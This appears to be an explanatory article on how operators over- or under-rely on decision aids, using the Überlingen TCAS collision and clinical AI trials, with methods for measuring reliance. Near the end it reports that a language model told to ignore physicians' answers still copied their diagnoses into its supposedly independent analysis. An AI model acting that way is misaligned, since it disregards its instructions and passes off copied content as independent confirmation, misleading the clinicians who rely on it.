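# Preventing failures of shared human-machine decisions in safety-critical work, and testing whether the remedies work

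## Four ways a shared decision goes wrong

In aviation, medicine, shipping and industrial process control, a machine and a person often share a safety-critical decision. The machine (the aid) gives an alert, prediction or recommendation. A trained person (the operator), such as a pilot, doctor, air traffic controller or emergency dispatcher, then decides what to do. This arrangement is attractive because each can catch some of the other's errors. A radiologist may see that the software has marked a harmless fold of skin as a tumour, and the software may mark a tumour that the radiologist missed.

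The outcome then depends on both the operator and the aid, so the aid's accuracy alone is a poor guide to it. Suppose an aid is right on 90 percent of yes-or-no decisions, and the operator accepts 85 percent of its right advice and 60 percent of its wrong advice. Together they decide correctly in 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 80.5 percent of cases. Always following the aid would give 90 percent, so the operator makes the result worse despite catching four in ten of the aid's mistakes. Right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice here, so rejecting one percent of the right advice causes as many errors as accepting nine percent of the wrong advice. (This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are in safety work.) Designers want appropriate reliance, which means that the operator accepts the aid's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

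### The four failures

The usual terms for relying badly on a machine come from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of research on the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor a system poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. For an aid that gives advice, misuse means relying on it when it is wrong or fails to give needed advice. Disuse means ignoring, rejecting or switching off an aid whose advice is right.

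*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001) starts from the observation that operators often make both mistakes, but it cites Parasuraman and Riley for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

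Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator is left to do whatever the machine doesn't. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. This matters when investigating a failure, because a nurse who ignores an alarm may be reacting to a threshold that somebody else set badly years before.

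Lee and See connect misuse and disuse to trust. An operator's trust is well calibrated when it matches what the aid can do. Operators tend to misuse an aid they trust more than its performance warrants, and to disuse one they trust less than it warrants. Raising trust therefore helps only where trust is too low, and does harm when the aid is poor. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so reliance does not always follow trust. A busy operator, for example, may follow an aid they distrust because they have no time to check it.

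Much misuse comes from automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over contrary evidence. It can lead operators to follow wrong advice, which is an error of commission, or to miss something because the aid did not flag it, which is an error of omission. A doctor who prescribes the drug a program recommends despite an allergy noted in the chart makes an error of commission. The error of the Royal Majesty's crew was closer to one of omission. A trial in which the aid sometimes raises a false alarm will measure errors of commission but can miss errors of omission entirely.

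Misuse and disuse are things an operator does, but the advice itself can also be bad in ways that have little to do with its average accuracy. One of these is instability, where the advice changes direction or content more than the situation warrants, within one case, between repeated runs or after a software update. A hospital program would be unstable if it recommended treatment, then waiting, then treatment again within an hour while the patient's measurements barely changed, but not if it changed its recommendation because the patient got worse.

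Incomprehensibility means that the operator cannot tell, in the time available, what the advice requires, why it was given or when it is likely to be wrong. One example is the cockpit instruction "adjust vertical speed", which means the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010), a study from the European air navigation organisation, describes frequent cases in which crews unintentionally manoeuvred in the wrong direction after hearing it.

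The four categories, which add instability and incomprehensibility to Parasuraman and Riley's pair, are a working division rather than a standard taxonomy. They overlap, and a single accident can involve several of them.

### What TCAS does

The instruction to adjust vertical speed comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry as a last defence against mid-air collision. It needs no ground equipment. The onboard unit sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply automatically with data such as altitude. It calculates the other aircraft's distance from the time the reply takes and its bearing from a directional antenna, then projects both flight paths forward to the point where the aircraft would be closest. It repeats this every second.

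The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) gives the timings of TCAS warnings in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), its report on a 2002 collision. At cruising height, TCAS issues a traffic advisory, "traffic, traffic", 48 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The crew should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. If both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

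TCAS issues advisories, and the pilot flies the manoeuvre. Its calculations assume that the pilot will start the manoeuvre within five seconds and reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If that is not enough, TCAS can strengthen the advisory to 2,500 feet per minute. Version 7, current in 2002, could also issue a reversal, an advisory to do the opposite of the previous one.

### The Überlingen collision

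On the night of 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people aboard, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles over southern Germany. They collided near Überlingen on Lake Constance, and all 71 people died.

Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both flights. Only one controller was in the control room, working two screens and two radio frequencies while his colleague rested, and he was occupied with a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen. Technicians had put the radar system into a fallback mode, which disabled a visual conflict alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. Nothing at his workstation showed that the alert was off. The direct telephone lines were also down. Controllers in Karlsruhe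 received a similar alert and tried to phone Zurich eleven times, but never got through.

The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before impact. By then TCAS had already issued its traffic advisories.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory; the co-pilot is away from his seat |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins an instruction to descend to 35,000 feet; the commander orders the descent | Level at 36,000 feet |
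| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "climb, climb", just as the pilot pushes the nose down | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain takes over from the autopilot about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction and the crew acknowledges it | Starting to descend |
| 21:35:10 | Descending | TCAS: "increase descent"; the captain complies |
| 21:35:19 | The crew does not react to the Boeing's radio call | The crew reports a "TCAS descent"; the controller does not notice the call |
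| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb"; the descent continues | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew received conflicting instructions from the controller and TCAS, and they had started to follow the controller's before TCAS gave any. Three seconds after the TCAS instruction "climb, climb", a co-pilot with no official duties on that flight pointed it out. The commander, an instructor in the right-hand seat, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The co-pilot asked, "descend?", and the controller's second call cut the discussion short. The controller also told them that the other aircraft was at their two o'clock, to the right, when it was at ten o'clock, to the left. When the TCAS advisory strengthened, the same co-pilot spoke up again, but nobody took up the point.

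BFU could not establish why the commander chose as he did, but it offers several possible reasons, alone or in combination. He may have had high expectations of air traffic control and been reluctant to question it. He may have had reservations about following a TCAS advisory over a controller's instruction. Or he may not have known that the other aircraft would normally receive a complementary advisory. BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller's instruction had not come first, which is plausible, but nobody survived to confirm it.

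The Tupolev's crew had inconsistent written guidance on whether to follow TCAS or the controller. Their operations manual flatly banned manoeuvring against an advisory, but it also ranked the controller's instructions among the most important tools for avoiding collisions, and its table of crew actions listed the response to "climb, climb" as a recommendation. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and international procedures left the choice to the pilot's best judgement. BFU counted the incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the systemic causes of the accident. The Tupolev's crew had also never practised with TCAS in a simulator. The Boeing's crew had, but their exercises did not include a controller contradicting the advisory.

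Once the Tupolev was going down, the useful advice would have been a reversal: let the Tupolev descend and send the Boeing up. Version 7 could issue one only if all of these conditions held:

- at least 9 seconds had passed since the first resolution advisory;
- at least 4 seconds remained before the calculated collision;
- the predicted separation was larger in the new direction than in the old one, and more than 100 feet;
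- the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction.

The time limits left a window of a little over 20 seconds. But the last condition required the Tupolev to be more than 100 feet below the Boeing, and it never was. The aircraft started about 50 feet apart in height and descended at similar rates, and eight seconds before impact the difference was still under 100 feet. The Boeing crew's compliance with "increase descent" made things worse by narrowing the gap. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, calls the pattern a "vertical chase" and reports that researchers found eight other such events in Europe over five years.

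According to BFU, the limits on reversals were there to prevent frequent reversals and so keep TCAS trustworthy. Engineers already knew that the logic had defects. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) dates a proposed correction to 2000, two years before the collision, and a later version of the software changed the rule. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, names the logic as a contributory factor both at Überlingen and in a 2001 accident near Yaizu, Japan, whereas BFU found no malfunction and left the logic off its list of causes. They can both be right, because the units worked as specified but the specification did not cope with two aircraft descending side by side.

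Disuse is the clearest of the four failures at Überlingen. The Tupolev's crew heard correct advice to climb and descended instead. Incomprehensibility probably played a part too, in a limited sense. The crew understood the word "climb", but in the seconds they had, they may not have understood that the advisory took priority over the controller's instruction and that the other aircraft had been told to descend.

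The problem was that neither unit ever changed the direction of its advice, even after the situation had changed, so there was no instability in this case.

Misuse is harder to judge. BFU judged that the Boeing's crew reacted correctly, so it would be odd to call their response misuse, although following an advisory that led them into the other aircraft looks like an error of commission. They had almost no information to check the advisory against. At night, closing at about 700 knots, they could not judge the other aircraft's height by eye. The captain could have heard the controller telling the Tupolev to descend, but his own advisory sounded during the last second of that call, and BFU thinks he probably never connected the two. The controller's case is less clear. He did not know that his visual alert was off, so he may have taken the lack of an alert to mean that there was no conflict,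 which would be an error of omission. However, BFU does not show that he was relying on the alert, and his workload is enough to explain why he looked too late.

### How one failure leads to another

The limits on reversals were a remedy for instability, but at Überlingen they blocked a correction that the crews needed. Other remedies also tend to replace one problem with another.

False alarms are the best-known cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley point out that they are a common one. They often occur because whoever set the alarm did not consider how rare the dangerous condition is. For example, an alarm might catch 99 percent of real emergencies and go off in only 1 percent of safe cases. If one case in a thousand is an emergency, then 100,000 cases include 100 emergencies, and the alarm catches 99 of them. It also goes off in 999 of the 99,900 safe cases, so only about 9 percent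 of its alarms signal a real emergency. After a few months of this, ignoring the alarm starts to look reasonable, but an operator who does so will eventually ignore a real emergency.

Making the alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more real emergencies. If operators respond by trusting the quieter system more, they stop looking for what it fails to flag, and errors of omission replace disuse.

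Frequent reversals can damage trust in much the same way. A pilot who has heard "climb" and then "descend" within a few seconds has reason to wait and see, and with 35 seconds to act, waiting amounts to rejecting the advice. This is the reason to limit reversals, but under a stricter limit a crew may keep receiving an instruction for longer after it has stopped being right.

Unclear advice can lead operators to accept everything an aid recommends or nothing, because they cannot tell good recommendations from bad without seeing the reasons for them. Accepting everything is easier when time is short or when they expect blame for overriding the machine. Sometimes it is also the correct policy. BFU argued that pilots must follow every resolution advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, because a crew has no better basis for a decision in the time available. If the Tupolev's crew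 had followed this rule, one aircraft would have climbed while the other descended, and both crews would very probably have lived. But the rule protects a crew only if the other crew follows it too. The Boeing's crew followed their TCAS advisory, which kept them on course for the collision because the Tupolev was also descending.

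## Finding out which failure a system has

A remedy for one failure can cause another, so a designer needs to know which failure is present before choosing a remedy. Before anyone builds the system, an analyst can work out on paper how each exchange between operator and aid could go wrong. Once there is a simulator or a log of real decisions, the analyst can count how often each exchange goes wrong.

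### Mapping the exchanges before anything is built

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe a method with five steps. ("Left shifting" is engineers' jargon for moving a task to an earlier stage of a project.)

1. Draw an activity diagram with a separate lane for each person and machine, showing what each one does and decides.
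2. Mark every point where one lane passes something to another.
3. At each of these points, go through a general list of ways the exchange can fail.
4. Rewrite each general failure in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its possible causes and forward to its effects.

For step 3, they suggest looking at the exchange from both sides. For the operator, the analyst asks whether people will use the output as the designer intended, or misuse, abuse or disuse it. For the machine, the analyst checks six things: how often the output is acceptable, whether bad outputs follow a pattern, whether the same input always gives the same output, how much a small change in input alters the output, how the machine handles and reports uncertainty, and how well it copes near the edge of the conditions it was designed for.

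Larwood and colleagues use the example of an imaginary airport where an aid helps controllers schedule the runway. A pilot asks for an unplanned landing, the aid recommends a place in the landing sequence, and the controller accepts the recommendation or uses their own plan. A real incident in December 2023 inspired the example. A controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. Larwood and colleagues list three failures that can occur when the controller receives the recommendation: the recommended sequence may keep changing, the controller may be unable to understand it, or understanding it may take too long.

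A controller who repeatedly fails to understand the recommendation may develop one of the other two failures, either ignoring it (disuse) or accepting it anyway (misuse). The lack of understanding can be traced to the aid itself, which may handle unusual traffic badly or use an algorithm that reshuffles the sequence after a trivial change in the data. Finding the cause early is useful because a manager who sees only that controllers ignore the aid may order more training when the fault is in the algorithm.

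The same exercise works on existing systems. A map of the exchanges at Überlingen would include the radio call in which a crew tells the controller about a TCAS advisory. An analyst would then have to ask what happens if the call comes late or the controller misses it, as he did that night.

Analysts can't use the map to predict how often a failure will happen. Larwood and colleagues offer no fixed procedure for step 5, and they don't test whether analysts who use the method find more problems than analysts who don't. It is best to treat the result as a list of possible failures.

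### Counting right and wrong reliance

Investigators can find out how common misuse and disuse are by sorting past or simulated decisions according to whether the advice was right and whether the operator followed it. In an invented example with 1,000 yes/no decisions, the aid is right 900 times.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (900 cases) | 855, correct decision | 45, disuse |
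| Advice wrong (100 cases) | 60, misuse | 40, correct decision |

The table gives two error rates, each with its own denominator. The misuse rate is the share of wrong advice that operators follow, here 60 out of 100, or 60 percent. The disuse rate is the share of right advice that they reject, here 45 out of 900, or 5 percent. Together the operators and the aid get 895 decisions right. (With more than two options, rejecting wrong advice doesn't guarantee a correct decision, so the bottom right cell needs splitting.)

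The table is hard to fill in because many logs lack an independent standard, such as a biopsy result or a reconstruction of the flight paths, for judging which advice was right. In a simulator, investigators know the right answer because they design the scenario. The log also has to include cases in which the aid gave no advice, or the table will miss errors of omission.

Many studies report simpler numbers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance on AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the advice, and eight reported how often they switched their decision after seeing it. Neither number takes account of whether the advice was right. In the example, operators agree with the aid in 915 of 1,000 cases, or 91.5 percent. The rate would be the same if they followed all 900 right recommendations and 15 wrong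 ones, making 985 correct decisions, or if they followed all 100 wrong recommendations and 815 right ones, making only 815 correct decisions.

Trust questionnaires are no substitute either. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. In the experiment in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, however, people depended more on automation that was improving and less on automation that was getting worse, but their trust ratings didn't change. So a questionnaire can exaggerate a change in behaviour or miss it completely. It may also partly measure usability, since trust ratings in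 *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* correlated strongly with how usable participants found the system. A questionnaire can still help to explain why operators reject good advice, once the table has shown that they do.

### What the operator would have decided alone

A doctor who agrees with correct advice may have reached the same conclusion without it, so the table cannot show whether the aid made a difference. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states as a rule that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person's first decision already matched the advice. Only cases where the two differed are informative, and finding them requires recording the operator's decision before the advice appears. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recorded this initial decision.

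When an operator's first decision is on record, we can measure how often operators switch when they were wrong and the aid was right, and how often they hold firm when they were right and the aid was wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reports both proportions for ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks that ranged from skin cancer and colonoscopy images to fake hotel reviews. People disagreed with the aid in about a third of cases. Disagreements in which the aid was right made up 21 percent of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13 percent. People switched to right advice only 34 percent of the time and held firm against wrong advice 80 percent of the time. They therefore ended up wrong in about 14 percent of all cases because they kept a wrong answer, and in less than 3 percent because they gave up a right one.

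Disuse was therefore a much larger problem than misuse, and the tendency appeared in all ten datasets. Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, report that other researchers found the same in controlled studies of second-opinion systems. They add that novices tend to rely on an aid too much, while experts may rely on it too little. A particular hospital or control room may find something different, especially since most participants in this kind of research are not professionals. But these findings are a good reason not to assume that misuse is the problem just because it gets more attention.

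Some studies measure only misuse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of a 25 percent threshold as the true value. In about 7 percent of the aided estimates, a pathologist who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after receiving wrong advice.

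The 7 percent is a share of all cases, including those in which the AI was right, so it is not the misuse rate. If the AI had been wrong in a fifth of cases, the same number of reversals would be 35 percent of the cases with wrong advice. Some of these reversals might have happened without any advice, since a person who judges the same image again after two weeks may give a different answer. A comparison group that made both estimates without the AI would show how many.

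Asking for a first decision takes time and may change how people treat the advice that follows. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* suggests that this may have happened in its own experiment. A pilot who has five seconds to respond to TCAS can't record a decision first. In such work it is better to compare aided and unaided operators on similar cases.

Either way, the investigator should end up with scores on comparable cases for the operator alone, the aid alone, and the two together. Suppose the operators in the 1,000-case example would get 860 decisions right without the aid. Comparing only aided and unaided operators would show a success, because the aid raised their score from 860 to 895. Comparing only the aid and the pair would show a failure, because the operators lowered the aid's score from 900 to 895. Both results are correct, but the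 first comparison matters when deciding whether to introduce an aid, and the second when deciding whether operators should be able to overrule it.

### Sensitivity and threshold

A score such as 895 out of 1,000 doesn't show why operators go wrong. They may be unable to tell the cases apart, or they may be too ready or too reluctant to say yes. Signal detection theory separates these two causes.

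Suppose a radiologist privately scores every scan for how suspicious it looks. Scans with a tumour score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The decision threshold (c) is the score above which the radiologist says "tumour". If the radiologist lowers the threshold, they find more tumours and raise more false alarms, but their sensitivity stays the same.

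Both can be worked out from the hit rate H (the share of tumours that the radiologist reports) and the false alarm rate F (the share of healthy scans reported as tumours):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A radiologist with a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 50 percent has a sensitivity of about 1 and a threshold of about −0.5. Another with a hit rate of 50 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent has the same sensitivity but a threshold of about +0.5. If half of the scans contain tumours, both are right 67 percent of the time, but the first misses about a sixth of the tumours and the second misses half.

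An aid can move the threshold without changing accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 lay participants judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no aid, some received recommendations from a simulated aid that was right 70 percent of the time, and some could explore the evidence but received no recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In the three groups that received recommendations, however, the threshold was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than without an aid, so people needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Knowing more about the task didn't protect them from this. Exploring the evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference to the threshold, but it took people 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds with a bare recommendation. Word puzzles are very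 different from radiology, so the size of the shift may not be the same there. The study shows that a test that measures only accuracy can miss a change in the kind of error people make.

The same formulas apply to the question "is this advice right?" H is then the share of right advice that the operator follows, and F is the share of wrong advice that the operator follows. Low sensitivity means that the operator can't tell good advice from bad. A threshold in the wrong place means that the operator is too willing or too reluctant to accept advice in general.

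Berger and colleagues used this approach, counting only disagreements, and diagnosed different failures in different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 percent of the time and the aid 87 percent. People would have done much better by accepting more advice. In judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88 percent of the time and the aid 84 percent, and their threshold was already close to neutral. To benefit much more from the aid, they would have needed to get better at recognising its mistakes.

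### When the pair does worse than one of its members

*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) uses signal detection to model an operator who has their own evidence and an aid that either raises an alert or stays silent. The operator should need less evidence to decide there is a problem after an alert, and more without one. The better the aid, the more the two thresholds should differ.

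In one of Meyer and Kuchar's examples, the operator and the aid both have a sensitivity of 1, and a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. Without the aid, the operator's best threshold is −0.69. With it, the best threshold is −1.32 after an alert and +0.31 when there is no alert, a difference of about 1.6. Meyer and Kuchar define trust as the difference an operator uses divided by the best difference. An operator whose two thresholds differ by only 0.8 therefore trusts the aid about half as much as they should.

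Even with the best possible thresholds, the gain from pairing is often small. Meyer and Kuchar found that the sensitivity of the pair is at most roughly

√(d′ₕ² + d′ₐ² − 0.3 d′ₕ d′ₐ)

where d′ₕ belongs to the operator and d′ₐ to the aid. Their calculations for an operator with a sensitivity of 1 give these results:

| Sensitivity of the aid | Best sensitivity of the pair | Better member alone |
|---|---|---|
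| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1 (operator) |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1 (either) |
| 2 | 2.06 | 2 (aid) |

When the operator and the aid differ greatly in ability, combining them can improve only a little on the better one alone, while misplaced trust can make performance much worse. An operator who trusts a weak aid too much does worse than they would without it, and one who trusts a strong aid too little does worse than the aid would alone. When the two are about equally good, misplaced trust does far less harm, because relying entirely on the aid gives about the same performance as ignoring it.

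The model assumes that the operator and the aid have independent information. In practice they often use the same scan or radar picture, so the real gains are likely to be smaller still. The model also leaves out workload, and a mediocre aid may be worth having if it frees the operator to attend to something else.

In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, people generally gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. Task difficulty can increase or decrease their reliance on an aid. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people may rely on an aid when a task looks hard, even when they could judge better alone, but the aid also errs more often on hard tasks, and visible errors reduce trust. An investigator should therefore calculate the two error rates separately for easy and hard cases.

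### Measuring unstable and unclear advice

A practical measure of instability is the average number of times per case that the advice changes without new facts to justify it. Reviewers who can't see the advice go through a set of recorded cases and mark each moment when the facts required a different recommendation. The measure is the number of changes of advice that don't match one of these moments, divided by the number of cases. If the advice changes 90 times across 200 cases and 60 of those changes match the reviewers' marks, the other 30 amount to 0.15 unexplained changes per case.

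The reviewers should judge whether a new fact matters to the decision, since some input is nearly always changing. Larwood and colleagues give the example of a light that turns green whenever a measurement exceeds 50 percent. If the measurement hovers around 50, the light flickers in response to real changes in the data that no operator would care about.

To test repeated runs, testers can feed the aid exactly the same case several times. To test an update, they can run the old and new versions on the same recorded cases and examine each difference, because some will be corrections. They also need to count the moments when the advice should have changed and didn't. Otherwise an aid that never changes its advice gets a perfect score, as TCAS would have at Überlingen.

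Incomprehensibility is harder to measure, because operators may believe they understand an aid when they don't. A good test is whether they can predict its advice. The tester stops the simulator just before the aid gives its advice and asks the operator what it will be. In other cases, the tester shows the advice and asks whether it is wrong. The operator gets only as much time to answer as they would have in real work.

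If the aid is right 90 percent of the time, an operator who always answers "right" will score 90 percent without understanding anything. The investigator should therefore report the share of wrong advice that operators identify and the share of right advice that they wrongly suspect. Experts can often predict the aid's advice simply because they know the correct answer, so the cases in which the aid is wrong are the most revealing. These measures don't test whether the operator knows what an instruction means. To test that for "adjust vertical speed", the investigator should record which way the pilot first moves the controls.

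These measures also help to explain the table. Suppose operators reject 4 percent of correct advice when it has stayed the same and 20 percent when it has changed during the case. Instability is then a likely cause of the disuse. Cases in which the advice changes may be harder, so the difference isn't proof, but making the advice more stable is a better remedy to try than telling operators to trust the aid.

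### Weighing one failure against the other

Return to the 1,000 decisions, and suppose the designer introduces a remedy for misuse that makes operators more sceptical.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 855 | 810 |
| Right advice rejected (disuse) | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong advice followed (misuse) | 60 | 30 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 40 | 70 |
| Correct decisions | 895 | 880 |
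| Misuse rate | 60% | 30% |
| Disuse rate | 5% | 10% |

With the remedy, misuse halves but disuse doubles, and the number of correct decisions falls by 15. Anyone who looked only at misuse would conclude that the remedy had worked.

Signal detection analysis shows that the operators have become better at telling right advice from wrong, with sensitivity rising from 1.39 to 1.81. They have also become more reluctant to accept advice, with their threshold rising from −0.95 to −0.38. Because right advice is nine times as common as wrong advice, this extra caution loses more correct decisions than it gains. If the operators kept the new sensitivity and accepted advice more readily, they could get about 922 decisions right, more than the aid alone, so the designer might do better to adjust the remedy than to drop it.

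The remedy prevents 30 cases of following wrong advice but causes 45 cases of rejecting right advice. As it stands, it therefore reduces total harm only if following wrong advice does more than 45/30 = 1.5 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. The same arithmetic applies to leaving the decision to the aid, which would mean following all 100 wrong recommendations and rejecting none of the right ones. If harm were all that mattered, the aid alone would be the best choice when this harm ratio is below about 1.1, the original pair when it is between about 1.1 and 1.5, and the pair with the remedy when it is above 1.5.

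A general view that misuse is worse isn't enough to put a number on that ratio, because the harm depends on the decision the patient ends up with. A patient's cancer goes undetected whether the doctor accepts wrong advice against a biopsy or rejects correct advice to do one. The investigator should therefore draw up a separate table for each kind of advice. If the 30 errors prevented were all unnecessary biopsies and the 45 errors added were all missed cancers, the remedy would be a bad one, even though it halved misuse.

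## Stopping operators from following bad advice

Teaching operators that an aid makes mistakes does not always stop them from following its wrong advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which physicians with 20 hours of AI training still scored lower when experimenters had deliberately put errors in the advice. Designers can instead make operators decide before they see the advice, flag or withhold advice that looks doubtful, or replace a recommendation with the information behind it. Any of these changes can also make operators less willing to use correct advice, so designers who try one have to watch for that.

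### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see an answer before working out their own tend to start from it and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If operators have to record their own decision before seeing the advice, they can compare the two, and a wrong recommendation shows up as a disagreement they must settle. This is a form of cognitive forcing, a term for any design that makes operators think before accepting advice.

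Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*. Online participants swapped ingredients to make meals healthier, and a simulated AI suggested swaps, some of them wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. However, participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

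The best test of whether physicians should answer before or after seeing an AI's analysis had less encouraging results. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases with help from OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Without retraining the model, they instructed it to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and criticise both. One group of physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary references such as PubMed, and then had to keep or revise their answers after seeing the AI's analysis. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

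Physicians who answered first scored 75 percent before seeing the AI's analysis and 82 percent after. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85 percent. The 3-point difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

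So answering first seems to have reduced accuracy, as one would expect when the aid is more accurate than its users. The AI alone scored 87 or 90 percent, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, and a physician who anchors on an aid that good will usually end up closer to the right answer. People may also defend an answer once they have committed to it, which may partly explain why people in Berger and colleagues' datasets usually stuck to a wrong first answer when the aid was right. Those data don't show, however, whether recording the answer made them less willing to change it.

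The trial provides little evidence of how many bad recommendations the remedy stops, because Everett and colleagues did not deliberately put errors in the AI's advice. Among physicians who answered before seeing the advice, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. Some of those 12 may be cases of following bad advice, but there is no matching count for the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first. Besides working in a different order, the physicians who answered first automatically saw a table comparing their reasoning with the AI's, while the others could choose whether to see it.

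Answering first added an average of 57 seconds per case, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds, about 15 percent more time per case, and became significant. This delay may be acceptable in a clinic.

The AI also anchored on the physicians' answers, which is a more worrying side effect. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The AI had instructions to disregard them, but in 48 percent of sampled cases its supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses, compared with 3 percent when the AI answered first. The size of the effect is uncertain. The sample had only 29 cases from each group, and the 3 percent is puzzling because those physicians had read the AI's list before writing their own.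 Still, the danger is clear, because if the AI copies a physician's mistake, the physician will take it as confirmation from a second source.

The simplest fix is to withhold the physician's answer from the AI until it has finished its own analysis. The software can store the answer and reveal it only for the comparison. Everett and colleagues did not test this fix, and OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4 with newer models that may be less influenced by the physician's answer. A hospital can easily check its own model by running the same cases with no answer attached and then with a wrong one, and counting how often the advice moves towards the wrong answer.

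### Confidence signals and accuracy reminders

An operator who can't check every recommendation thoroughly needs to know which ones to check. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a nudge, a cue that steers people's attention but leaves them free to choose. They randomly assigned 72 physicians, all with some AI training, to judge six written cases with or without the nudge. Both groups could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. In three of the cases, the researchers had planted a clinically significant error in the recommendation.

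In every case, the nudge gave physicians the same reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. It also showed a percentage and a red, orange or green light indicating how far to trust the particular recommendation. Reviewers who did not know which physicians had seen the nudge scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians who had seen it scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge therefore probably helped, but the benefit could be anything from barely noticeable to large.

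The percentage did not come from ChatGPT alone. According to the trial's plan, in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of its registry entry, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average set the colour:

- red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical tests;
- orange if it was above that but below 100 percent;
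- green if it was 100 percent.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80 percent. Ratings of 90, 70 and 60 average 73, so the light is red. Ratings of 95, 90 and 85 average 90, so the light is orange. Green requires all three models to be completely confident, and even then the physician sees a standard safety warning.

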